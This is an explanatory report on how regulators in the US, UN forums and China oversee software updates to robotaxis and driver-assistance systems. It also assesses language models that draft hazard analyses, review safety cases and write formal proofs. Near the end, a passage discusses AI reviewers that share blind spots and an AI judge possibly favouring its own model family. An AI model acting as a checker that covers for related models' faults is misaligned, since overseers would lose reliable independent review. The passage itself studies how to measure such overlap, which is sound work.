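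A recall gives outsiders a record of the fault and a reason to check the remedy, which a quiet software fix would not. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent them a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query, partly because updated cars had continued to crash. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called the word "recall" anachronistic for a software update. The word may indeed mislead owners into thinking a car is unsafe to drive when the fix is already installed.

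Deciding which updates count as recalls is harder. The law requires no filing for an ordinary improvement, but almost any improvement to driving software makes some dangerous situation less likely. A release that makes a car brake earlier for cyclists could be a refinement or the remedy for a defect. The maker decides first, and it has a reason to call the release a refinement, because a defect is more embarrassing.

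Regulators must also decide what counts as a defect when nothing has broken. No federal standard yet sets out how an automated driving system must drive, so recalls of these systems depend on the law's general test of unreasonable risk. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a letter of 8 July 2026 in which NHTSA told driverless developers that it had found a clear pattern of their cars interfering with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", ISO 21448's term for poor performance without a malfunction. A company that receives such a letter will find it harder to argue that its software has no defect because it works as designed.

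The strength of the recall system is that NHTSA's workload does not depend directly on the number of releases. If a maker doubles its releases and each is half as likely to contain a defect, NHTSA has no more cases than before. A maker can also send a fix without waiting for permission, as Waymo did with its school-bus fix. The drawback is that nobody outside the company has to look at a release until it is on the road and the public has been exposed to any fault.

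### The federal position in late 2026

The Department of Transportation intends to keep self-certification and remove obstacles to driverless cars. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out what the agency has done since April 2025. The closest thing it describes to official approval of driving software is an exemption that manufacturers need before they can commercially deploy vehicles that do not meet an existing safety standard, for example because they have no steering wheel. A robotaxi that has ordinary controls and meets every standard needs no exemption.

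NHTSA used to attach conditions to such exemptions only rarely, and when it did, it fixed them for the life of the vehicle. It found that this did not suit software whose abilities keep changing. Since June 2025, it has split the decision into two parts. The exemption itself permanently requires that the vehicles remain under oversight, and a separate operational authorization sets what they may do for now. A company might start with slow driving in one district and later ask for broader terms, which NHTSA can grant quickly. NHTSA can also change the terms if a safety problem appears.

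The notice mainly links new authorizations to changes in permitted operation, so a company could presumably send many releases under the same authorization. Approving every release would take much more work. Under a separate programme for research and demonstrations, NHTSA handled a little over 360 projects with imported automated vehicles from 2016 to 2025, or about 36 a year, and it typically asked each applicant further questions. A single company with 26 releases a year would add 26 cases, almost three-quarters of that yearly average.

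NHTSA has also narrowed its order on crash reporting, but Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, wants the reports expanded. Each would state whether the car had left its operating domain, whether a system had failed and whether a remote worker was involved. It also wants companies to report their mileage.

New voluntary federal guidance is at an early stage. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, NHTSA told a UN working group in October 2026 that it would publish draft chapters one at a time and accept comments on the topics until 31 July 2027. The chapters may cover safety cases, safety management and improvements made after deployment.

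### Auditing how a maker updates its cars

Countries in a 1958 UN agreement recognise each other's approvals of vehicles and parts. For example, if the Dutch authority approves a car's steering under a UN regulation, Germany accepts the approval. This system was designed for vehicles that stayed the same after sale. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, adapts it to software updates.

Regulation 156 requires an approval authority or its technical service, a testing organisation that the vehicle maker usually pays, to audit the maker's software update management system. It does not require an official to read every update. If the procedures are adequate, the maker gets a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker must be able to identify every software version in its vehicles, work out which other systems depend on the software it is changing, and confirm that the new version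 suits each vehicle that will receive it. It must also assess whether the update affects anything an authority has approved, and record its reasons.

The United Nations' *UN R156* also requires the vehicle to protect updates against tampering and, if an installation fails, to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The maker submits a representative vehicle to the technical service for tests and hands over a formal package of documents. It may keep more detailed material itself, but must let the authority inspect it.

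An identifier links each car's software to its approvals. Its technical name is RXSWIN, where X is the number of a regulation, so the steering regulation, number 79, has an R79SWIN. Suppose a maker changes the steering software:

1. Its engineers assess whether the change affects any characteristic that the steering approval covers.
2. If it does not, they record that conclusion and send the update, and the R79SWIN stays the same.
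3. If it does, the maker asks the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The authority may want new tests.
4. Once it has the approval, the maker gives the software a new R79SWIN.

An inspector can read the number from the car through a standard connector and compare it with the approval records. This would reveal a car running software that nobody had approved, but not a dangerous update that the maker had wrongly classed as having no effect, because the number would be unchanged. The arrangement therefore depends on the maker's change impact analysis, much as aviation's depends on who decides that a change is minor. If Waymo's engineers had overlooked the link behind the school-bus fault, the number would not have changed.

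GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would add software identification and update rules to 13 regulations, including those on braking, steering and driver assistance. When a regulation becomes stricter or a maker changes its hardware, cars already on the road may need different software from cars still leaving the factory. Under the proposal, a maker could hold separate approvals for the two groups and extend an approval to cover updates to cars it no longer builds. The UN working party discussed the plan in September 2026 and asked for a revised version at its next session.

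### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

Regulation 156 covers how a maker delivers updates but barely addresses how well a car drives. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts that cover driving performance. Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, so it provides for official approvals that other countries recognise. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members also include the United States and China. That agreement lets each country decide how to enforce the requirements.

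Both texts depart from the usual fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and its reports from the road than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that authorities must audit the management system, that it must cover the full life of the driving system, and that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the maker must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads to validate the system.

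Fixed tests for software can give misleading results. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars in Europe whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Its diesel cars passed both European and US certification, and the fraud began to emerge in 2014, when researchers measured emissions on the road. A robotaxi maker could get similarly misleading results without cheating, because engineers who repeatedly retrain a model against known scenarios can improve its score more than its driving.

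#### What an update requires

An update affects all three elements the new rules rely on. The management system must include a way to handle changes, and the maker must keep the safety case accurate for the software on the road. Consumer Reports considers this one of the draft's main strengths, because a single round of paperwork before launch would soon be out of date. Reports from the road can prompt further changes. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the maker must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to refine its hazard analysis.

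According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UN paper on artificial intelligence in vehicles, cars do not learn while they are in service. Retraining a model produces a new version of the system, which needs new verification, validation and assessment and a controlled update under Regulation 156. This rules out a model that changes unnoticed in a customer's car, but it also implies a great deal of assessment for a company that retrains every few weeks.

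It is still uncertain how large a change must be before an authority has to look at the safety case again. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, complained in February that the draft was unclear about how makers should handle changes to the operating domain after certification. It wanted a procedure that would not require full recertification for each small adjustment. In October, the European Commission proposed clearer links from events on the road to corrective action and a review of the approval. Both the complaint and the proposal suggest that the June texts left much open to interpretation.

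#### When the rules take effect

The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association, gives a similar date of late 2026 or early 2027. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

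The forum's vote was enough to establish the global regulation, but it did not make the regulation law in any country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country should then begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that concludes it cannot do so gives written notice with its reasons. The United States supported the text but can still decline to adopt it.

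The first authorities to use Regulation 185 may have to do so without official guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the guidance, meant to harmonise how countries apply the rules, will be considered for adoption in March 2027. Britain has also found requirements in the regulation with no matching assessment provision, and the reverse.

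Countries already plan to revise both texts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a request put forward in November 2026 would authorise at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. At its recent pace, Tesla could release about 36 versions of its driving software before the final drafts are due. The first meeting begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and the agenda listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes end-to-end systems. Japan raised the topic in October, partly because errors in these systems are hard to trace.

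Until Regulation 185 takes effect, manufacturers in Europe have narrower routes to approval. The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which also supplement tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Driver-assistance systems come under UN Regulation 171, under which the driver is responsible for controlling the vehicle at all times.

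### The dispute over reading a safety case before release

The Alliance supported adopting the global regulation but opposes bringing its system of review into US law. It argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisaged. The draft set no time limit for a decision and no procedure for appeals. It did not say how often authorities should audit a management system or whether one country would accept another's audit. The Alliance also argues that heavy documentation can freeze specifications and slow the frequent updates that make cars safer.

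It would prefer officials to audit documents after deployment and concentrate on problems that appear on the road. Where the rules call for an independent reviewer, it wants makers to be allowed to use their own employees from a separate part of the company. It says that outside reviewers would need access to trade secrets, and that a shortage of qualified reviewers could delay releases.

Consumer Reports takes the opposite view, arguing that without independent assessment, a safety case risks becoming the maker's own unreviewed statement that its car is safe enough. It would accept a review by either NHTSA or independent experts, so it does not insist on a large new government department.

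The Alliance speaks for companies that would bear the cost, but its point about capacity is hard to dismiss. NHTSA has been losing staff, including people who could understand a safety case, and the Commission's own list of amendments in October included harmonised audits and mutual recognition of certificates. Still, a shortage of reviewers is a reason to train more of them or limit what they read, and it does not show that their review would be worthless. The 737 MAX also counts against relying on a company's own employees.

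The Alliance also objects that American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, so an engineer who records a doubt in a safety case may be supplying evidence for a future lawsuit. The draft also stated that a car's driving "shall not cause collisions", which could make any crash the car caused look like a breach of the rules. Engineers who expect lawsuits may write more cautiously and less honestly, and reviewers would learn less from the safety case. Legal protection for internal safety analyses would reduce the problem, but it would also keep some of the evidence from people injured in a crash.

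Neither side can cite a clear test of its position. An outside reviewer who had read Waymo's safety case before the August 2025 release might have caught the school-bus fault, or might have approved the release as Waymo did.

One British proposal would reduce the amount of reading by letting an authority approve a driving system as a separate unit, as it already does with lamps and tyres. Carmakers could then fit the system to several models without a full assessment each time. The British paper itself lists difficulties: braking distance and sensor position depend on the vehicle, a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible for a fault.

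### Filing and approval in China

China's industry ministry and its market regulator issued a joint notice on 28 February 2025 that deals with vehicle approval, recalls and over-the-air updates together. A maker has to file an update before sending it, and what else it must do depends on the change. For an update that leaves the vehicle's approved characteristics alone, filing is enough. If the update alters them, the maker has to show that the vehicle still meets the standards and, where necessary, have its product approval amended. Updates that involve automated driving at Level 3 or above need the ministry's approval. (At Level 3, the system does the driving but a person must be ready to take over when asked.)

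The notice also forbids makers to use updates to conceal defects. An update that repairs a defect is a recall, which the maker files with the market regulator. Xiaomi filed such a recall in September 2025 for 116,887 of its SU7 cars, because their motorway driver assistance could fail to recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. In the United States, a maker might have argued that such an update was an improvement rather than a recall.

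Pressure on carmakers had grown after three students died in a crash in March 2025. Their car, an SU7, had been using driver assistance until seconds before the impact. In April, Reuters reported that the ministry had told carmakers to stop using unapproved updates to customers' cars to test and improve driver assistance.

Mandatory standards supply the technical detail. GB 44496-2024, the standard for software updates, resembles UN Regulation 156 in requiring a management system for updates and an identifier for approved software. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to types approved earlier from 1 January 2028. The ministry's September 2025 draft standard for driver assistance proposed a start date of 1 January 2027. The standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, came out on 30 July 2026 and covers Levels 3 and 4. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies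 to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

It is unclear whether makers now update their cars less often. Filing does not prevent frequent updates, since roughly 200 were counted for BYD's Ocean and Dynasty cars in 2025, when the notice applied for ten months. But one year's count cannot show whether updates have become less frequent. A useful comparison would count only updates to driving functions, by the same makers, before and after the notice.

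The main argument for filing is that it gives the government a list of changes before anything goes wrong. After the school-bus violations, NHTSA had to ask Waymo for its history of changes. A Chinese official investigating a similar fault should already have a record of each update, although the filing may describe the change too briefly to explain the fault. Prior approval also makes it harder for a maker to test updates on its customers.

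Prior filing and official review can also delay a safety fix. A company that finds its cars driving past stopped school buses would want to correct them that night, and each day of review would prolong the danger. Filing also lets the manufacturer classify each update first, as the UN system does. If officials receive more filings than they can read, the filings will still help them after an accident but will prevent few accidents.

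The table uses invented figures to show how differently the three workloads grow. Suppose an authority oversees 20 makers, each with 26 releases a year. One release in 50 leads to a defect investigation, one in ten affects an approval, and the authority audits each maker's update process every three years. The table leaves out the original approval of each vehicle and China's own process audits.

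| Official cases per year | 26 releases per maker | 52 releases per maker |
|---|---|---|
| United States: defect investigations | 10 | 21 |
| UN rules: process audits | 7 | 7 |
| UN rules: changes to approvals | 52 | 104 |
| China: filings | 520 | 1,040 |
| China: changes that need approval | 52 | 104 |

A filing about a music app may take an official minutes, while an investigation can last more than a year. The share of releases that affect an approval matters most. If every retrained driving model counts as affecting one, the number of changes to approvals rises from 52 to 520, and auditing the process instead of the product saves the authority very little work.

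### Approving future changes in advance

American medical device regulators have a way to keep that number down. In December 2022, Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes changes the maker expects to make later, and the maker can make them without a new application if it stays within the plan. In December 2024, the FDA published final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI.

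A plan has three parts. The first lists the intended changes, which should be specific and few enough for the maker to verify each one. The second is a protocol that sets in advance how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update, as well as the results the model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. For example, the plan for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might allow the maker to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner, but to release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of bleeds in a test set it has never seen. Using the program to look for tumours would need a new application, because the FDA never reviewed that use.

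If plans covered nine in ten of the changes that affect approvals, the authority in the illustration would handle about 5 such changes a year instead of 52, though it would also have to review 20 plans from time to time. The plans would also address the Alliance's complaint about full recertification for small adjustments.

This approach would suit some driving software. For example, a maker could propose to retrain the part that recognises school-bus lights, using new images from cities where its cars already operate. The plan would set a minimum detection rate for each pattern of lights in daylight, darkness and rain. It would also require tests of the whole car, since a change that improves one component can make another work worse, as in the school-bus fault.

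A plan would have to limit gradual decline as well. Suppose it allows each release to have up to 1% more failures than the one before, because tests cannot detect a smaller difference. After 26 releases, the failure rate could be 30% higher than the original (1.01^26 ≈ 1.30), although every release had passed. To prevent this, the maker should compare each release with the version the authority first approved. The maker also needs new test cases, because engineers who see the same results 26 times a year will start to adapt the model to the test.

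The FDA's approach suits end-to-end systems poorly. It works when the maker can describe a change and say what it will leave alone, which nobody can do for a single retrained network. An accurate plan would have to list all of the car's driving as subject to change, and its protocol would amount to a complete safety assessment. A narrow plan would also exclude new cities, freeways and heavier rain, so it would help the fastest-expanding companies least. Medical programs also tend to face an easier test, because many of them advise a doctor and their makers can measure errors on a few thousand labelled scans. A robotaxi acts by itself, and its most serious failures are too rare to measure that way.

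Authorities in Europe and China already approve vehicles, so they could in principle accept a change control plan as part of an approval. NHTSA does not approve ordinary vehicles in advance, so it could attach a plan only to an exemption. NHTSA says its new operational authorizations allow its first review to focus on what a vehicle can do now, without working out terms for possible future changes. A change control plan would require those terms at the start, and reviewers who can judge whether a test will catch faults in software that nobody has written yet.

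## Using AI and formal proof to do the checking

A change control plan spares an authority some reviews, but the maker still has to analyse each change, test it and keep the safety case up to date. Researchers have tried to pass parts of this work to AI language models and to software that checks mathematical proofs. A language model can draft a hazard analysis or review a safety case quickly, but its mistakes often look plausible. A proof checker is very unlikely to accept an invalid proof, but it can only check claims that someone has written in exact terms.

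### Drafting a hazard analysis

In an early study, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) discussed three versions of a simple system with ChatGPT to look for possible causes of hazards. They concluded that such models may be useful to a human analyst. In *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) automated the whole draft.

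Engineers give the software a short description of a driving function. A script then sends a series of prompts to the language model GPT-4 and passes each answer on to the next step:

1. The model lists malfunctions, such as steering when the car should not, or failing to steer when it should.
2. It describes driving scenarios in detail.
3. The script combines malfunctions with scenarios, since this step needs completeness and no creativity.
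4. The model describes each resulting hazardous event and rates its severity.
5. For every event that could injure someone, the script asks the model for a safety goal.

The output is a table for experts to review. The researchers tried this on a function that steers around an obstacle, partly because few documents about it are public. GPT-4 listed suitable hazards for automatic emergency braking without any instructions, but its analysis of the steering function was wrong. A model can therefore look competent on a familiar function by repeating published analyses, then fail on a new function in the next release.

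Nine safety experts from three companies reviewed 20 of the hazardous events without knowing that a machine had written them, and made 71 comments. In one event, the scenario described a truck approaching from the left, but the severity rating was based on a stationary truck. Other events did not follow from the malfunction, some severity ratings lacked reasons, and many safety goals repeated each other in different words. One expert asked whether the analysis covered sharp turns, where unwanted steering could make the car unstable.

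The experts also scored the draft against ten criteria. It scored well for having a safety goal for every event that could cause injury, but the script guaranteed that. The experts disagreed about whether the draft included all the relevant events and whether it described them correctly, and two experts gave it the lowest possible score on each question.

None of this shows what share of the real hazards the model missed, because the experts had no complete list for comparison and the model had picked the 20 events from a larger set. One expert who criticised the choice of scenarios admitted that finding scenarios is "more like a craft" and that no systematic method exists.

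The software produced its draft in less than a day, not counting the experts' review. Nouri and colleagues say a team of experts typically takes far longer, but they did not time such a team.

For a second version, the researchers used a carmaker's internal instructions and a new function that its engineers had already analysed. The model now proposed four kinds of goal for each event. If a robotaxi might move off beside a stopped school bus, for example, the goals could be to forbid the move, keep the car off that street at school hours, give the children more warning, and limit the car's speed. The software also searched for existing goals that covered the event, which is useful after an update, when most goals already exist.

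Four of the carmaker's engineers tried this version. They found the goals broadly comparable to human-written ones, although some were irrelevant and others did not fully cover the hazard. The researchers chose not to let the model remove the irrelevant goals because it might also remove a necessary one, so engineers have to read them all.

The engineers therefore write less but still have to read a lot. In the illustrative company with 50 engineers, work on affected items takes 600 of the 3,100 hours for each release. If drafting tools halved that time, the company would need about five fewer engineers.

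### Newer models on industrial cases

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) compared nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with certified safety engineers. The researchers collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects and used 1,000 to score the models. In every case, a car produces drive force when it should not, but the traffic, road and weather differ.

With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored more than 0.95 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk. But no model scored above 0.20 for reproducing the experts' chain of events with the details that mattered. In one example, a model correctly described a rear-end collision but left out that the road ran downhill and that the other car was 33 metres ahead. The scenario printed with this example does not mention the slope, so the model may have lost marks for omitting a detail it was never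 given.

Rating the risk was also difficult. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the people involved can avoid harm). They then use a fixed table to convert these ratings into a risk class. The lowest class, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and classes A to D require increasingly strict safety work.

Wu and colleagues tested each model with two styles of prompt, for 18 combinations in total. For comparison, they also wrote a few fixed rules, such as giving the highest severity to any case that involves a pedestrian or cyclist. The scores below weight rare and common ratings equally, and a perfect score is 1.

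| What was rated | Best model | Fixed rules | Combinations that the rules beat, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 |
| Risk class | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 |

The best combination got the risk class right 53% of the time. Two engineers independently reviewed the reference answers and agreed on about 90% of them, though agreeing on an existing answer is easier than producing the same one from scratch.

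Prompting the models to write out their reasoning made a dangerous mistake more common. With worked examples alone, the models wrongly put 14.9% of the cases in classes A to C into QM. When they also had to explain their reasoning, this rose to 41.0%. An engineer who trusted these ratings would leave out safety measures that the hazard requires. Models also rated hazards too high. In one case, a car was already slowing down and a person was crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose class B, but a model judged the situation almost uncontrollable and chose D, which would have led to unnecessary work.

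The test covers only one malfunction, and stronger models have come out since, so the best tools may now do better. Until someone measures that, engineers have good reason to check every controllability rating and look for missing scenario details.

*ARGOS* (2026) points out that most AI tools for hazard analysis start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift". But a general-purpose robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no complete list of tasks. Putting a pan of hot oil on a shelf and handing it to a child may need similar movements, but the risks are very different. *ARGOS* proposes finding hazards by reasoning about combinations of attributes instead.

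### Reviewing a safety case

According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The paper tests whether language models could do some of the reviewing.

The researchers collected five published arguments, four about safety and one about security. One concerns the part of Baidu's Apollo software that predicts the paths of other road users, and another a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. The models reviewed four of the arguments, and the fifth served as a worked example. The longest argument has 76 elements, so these were small tests compared with reviewing a 500-page safety case.

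GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed arguments written as structured text. In each review, the model checked whether the evidence supported the claims, looked for structural errors, looked for unclear wording or looked for counterarguments. It then returned a list of problems, suggested corrections and a score for the argument. Each model was tested with three styles of prompt and five repetitions, which produced 960 reviews in total.

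Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in these arguments, so they could not calculate how many the models found. They also did not measure how often the models agreed with human reviewers. Instead, one researcher rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when given a worked example. On usefulness alone, it scored 1.9 for finding structural errors and between 2.8 and 3.0 for the other tasks, where 3 means moderately useful.

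A few faults were known in advance. In the argument for the pump, several claims share a label, which the notation forbids. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicates but often missed some, whereas a short conventional program could find them all. Gemini 2.0 Flash listed both claims labelled G3 as lacking evidence, although one had it. All four models sometimes overlooked claims that the writers had left without support.

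The models also raised false alarms about documents that the arguments cite but the researchers could not supply. A company could provide its own documents, but the model would then have to evaluate test reports and simulation results as well as the argument.

A human reviewer would still have to check the reported problems, look for missed ones and decide whether the evidence is strong enough. All four models are now old, and newer ones may need less correction. But a company that wants to skip some of the human review needs to know how many faults the model misses, and it cannot learn that from this study.

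### Updating a safety case automatically

Some of the work of updating a safety case is clerical. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that regenerates parts of the argument when a specification or a verification result changes. Its example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slowing down if radiation passes one threshold and stopping if it passes a higher one.

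A tool called PRISM calculates probabilities for the robot's missions, and the program turns PRISM's specifications and results into claims with evidence. If the engineers change a specification and run PRISM again, they don't have to rewrite those claims. They still have to link the results of another verification tool by hand.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also want engineers to attach to each claim an estimate of the effort needed to renew its evidence. After an update, they would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Software could renew the evidence that was easy to renew, while people worked on the claims that were complex or mattered most. So far, the researchers have tried only the design stage, on an illustrative robot, and they have not measured how much time the approach saves.

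*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that each new version of a safety case should include regression tests, incident trends and release approvals, with dates and automatic links to earlier versions. Part of the argument would compare the safety of the updated system with that of the previous one. As the mileage calculations for versions A and B showed, this comparison can be no stronger than the grounds for believing that the update did no harm.

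Automatic updating can also make an incomplete argument look current. Suppose nobody at Waymo had written a claim about how the new predictions would affect the priority-vehicle features. A program could then have replaced the old prediction results with better ones and marked every claim as supported, even though the cars had begun driving past school buses.

### What a machine-checked proof shows

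A test shows what a program does with particular inputs, while a formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Suppose a runtime monitor receives the planner's command and a yes-or-no signal indicating whether there is a school bus with its lights flashing. If the signal is yes, the monitor holds the brakes. Otherwise, it passes on the planner's command.

Engineers want to prove that the monitor never lets the car move while the signal is yes. The claim only covers times when the signal is yes, and at those times the monitor holds the brakes whatever the planner has commanded. The claim is therefore true for every possible planner, including any retrained version.

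A practical monitor also needs memory. It might hold the brakes for two more seconds after the signal turns off, in case the camera has missed a flash. Engineers can prove claims about such a monitor by induction. They show that the claim is true when the monitor starts, and that if it is true before any step, it is also true after that step. Alternatively, a program called a model checker can examine every state the monitor can reach.

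The proof assumes that the signal is correct, that the computer works properly, that the brakes respond, and that holding them is the right response. If a police officer waved the car past the bus, the monitor would behave as proved and keep the car stopped.

Writing proofs by hand is slow. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and hardware), took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That covered 8,700 lines of code, or about eight lines per person per week. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

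Language models can now write many formal proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that their tendency to invent things does little harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately. A person doesn't need to read the proof, but does need to know that it proves the right claim.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

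In the largest recent example, Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source software libraries in October 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026), Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it fail. It turned these tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, where other software calls a library, would not cause failures under stated conditions.

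Rocq, an independent proof checker, confirmed that the proofs met the specifications. Claude also fixed faults it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. One fault, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Ordinary tests had missed such faults for years. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct.

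The proofs for these 123 libraries cover narrower properties than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel meets a full specification, so the effort they took can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years for seL4. Still, proving something useful about 123 libraries by hand would have been a very large project, and Claude did most of the work that used to make proofs so laborious.

The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a model of the Linux operating system. A robotaxi runs many programs at once, and they constantly exchange messages. Waymo's school-bus fault did not crash the software, so a proof that the software never crashes would not have revealed it.

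Theorem's *lf-lean* reports work 350 times as fast as manual verification on another task, translating material from the proof checker Rocq to another, Lean. People define once how to generate the specifications, and software can then check any number of translations without more human work. This is possible because the original material determines what each translation has to mean. Robotaxi developers have no such original to define how the car should drive.

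### Why recognising a bus is harder to prove

Controllers suit formal proof because engineers can state exactly what a controller should do. A rule such as "if radiation passes the higher threshold, stop" refers to a measurement and a command. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 with three verification tools on three case studies, each with one or two controllers. All three case studies passed every stage. The systems were small, and the researchers had to restrict variables to narrow ranges so that one tool could examine every state.

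Operating systems suit formal proof for a similar reason. The rule that one program must not write to another's memory refers only to programs and memory addresses. Proving that an operating system enforces this rule would strengthen the argument for partitioning.

Engineers would need an exact definition of what a school bus looks like to prove that a car recognises them, and nobody has one. Developers instead train networks on labelled photographs, but a network can label all of those correctly and still fail to recognise a bus it hasn't seen before.

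Researchers can prove narrower claims about neural networks. A common one is that small changes to a particular image, such as a 1% change in the brightness of any pixels, never change the network's answer. To prove this, they calculate with ranges of values instead of single values. Suppose one unit of a network computes:

y = max(0, 2a − b)

If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then y lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the network reports a bus whenever y is above 0.4, it will report a bus for every input in those ranges.

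In a network with many layers, the calculated ranges tend to widen until they are too wide to prove anything. An exact proof has to consider whether each unit's output is zero or positive. For 300 units, there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, although software can rule out most without checking them individually. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved some properties of networks of this size for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Those networks had only five inputs each, whereas a single camera image can contain millions of values.

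Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only small changes to one image, not a different bus seen from the side in heavy rain. No robotaxi company has published a proof that its cars recognise school buses.

Developers can combine a proof about the monitor with statistical evidence about recognition. To show with 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. After retraining the recognition network, they could keep the proof but would need new evidence that the monitor receives a reliable signal.

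### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

Suppose a language model misinterprets the traffic law and treats a stopped school bus as safe to pass once the children have reached the pavement. If it writes the driving software, the car will move off too early. If it also writes the hazard analysis, it may omit this hazard, and if it reviews the safety case, it will find that the software and the analysis agree. Dividing these jobs among related models could have the same result, because they may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

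If two reviewers each miss a share p of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The table shows the result when each of them misses 10%.

| Correlation between their misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (they miss the same faults) | 10% |

If two reviewers each catch 90% of faults, the second will catch 90% of the faults the first missed when their misses are independent, but only 45% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more reviewers does not fix a shared blind spot. If every available model overlooks a type of fault that makes up 5% of the total, ten models together will still miss at least 5%.

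#### Using different models

A company could have one developer's model write the software and another's review it, but there is little evidence on how much this helps. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the four models' scores for the same arguments agreed about as well as chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Models that gave random scores would also agree only by chance, so this result doesn't show that the four missed different faults. All four overlooked some duplicate labels and some unsupported claims.

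Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that different models share weaknesses. Their nine models came from six developers, yet all nine became worse at rating both severity and controllability when they had to write out their reasoning. Wu and colleagues did not report how often two models got the same case wrong, which is the figure a company would need.

The automatic judge, Qwen3.6-Max, was tested for favouring models from its own family. It and GPT-5.5 both scored answers from two other Qwen models. Their scores followed the human experts' scores about equally well, with correlations that differed by at most 0.027. This is reassuring, but the test would have missed a bonus that the Qwen judge added equally to every Qwen answer, because that would not have changed its correlation with the experts.

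#### Planting known faults

A company can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by planting faults and counting how many both miss. With 100 planted faults, two independent reviewers who each miss 10% should miss about one in common. If they missed five or more in common, the company could be fairly sure that their misses were related, because independent reviewers would do so less than 1% of the time.

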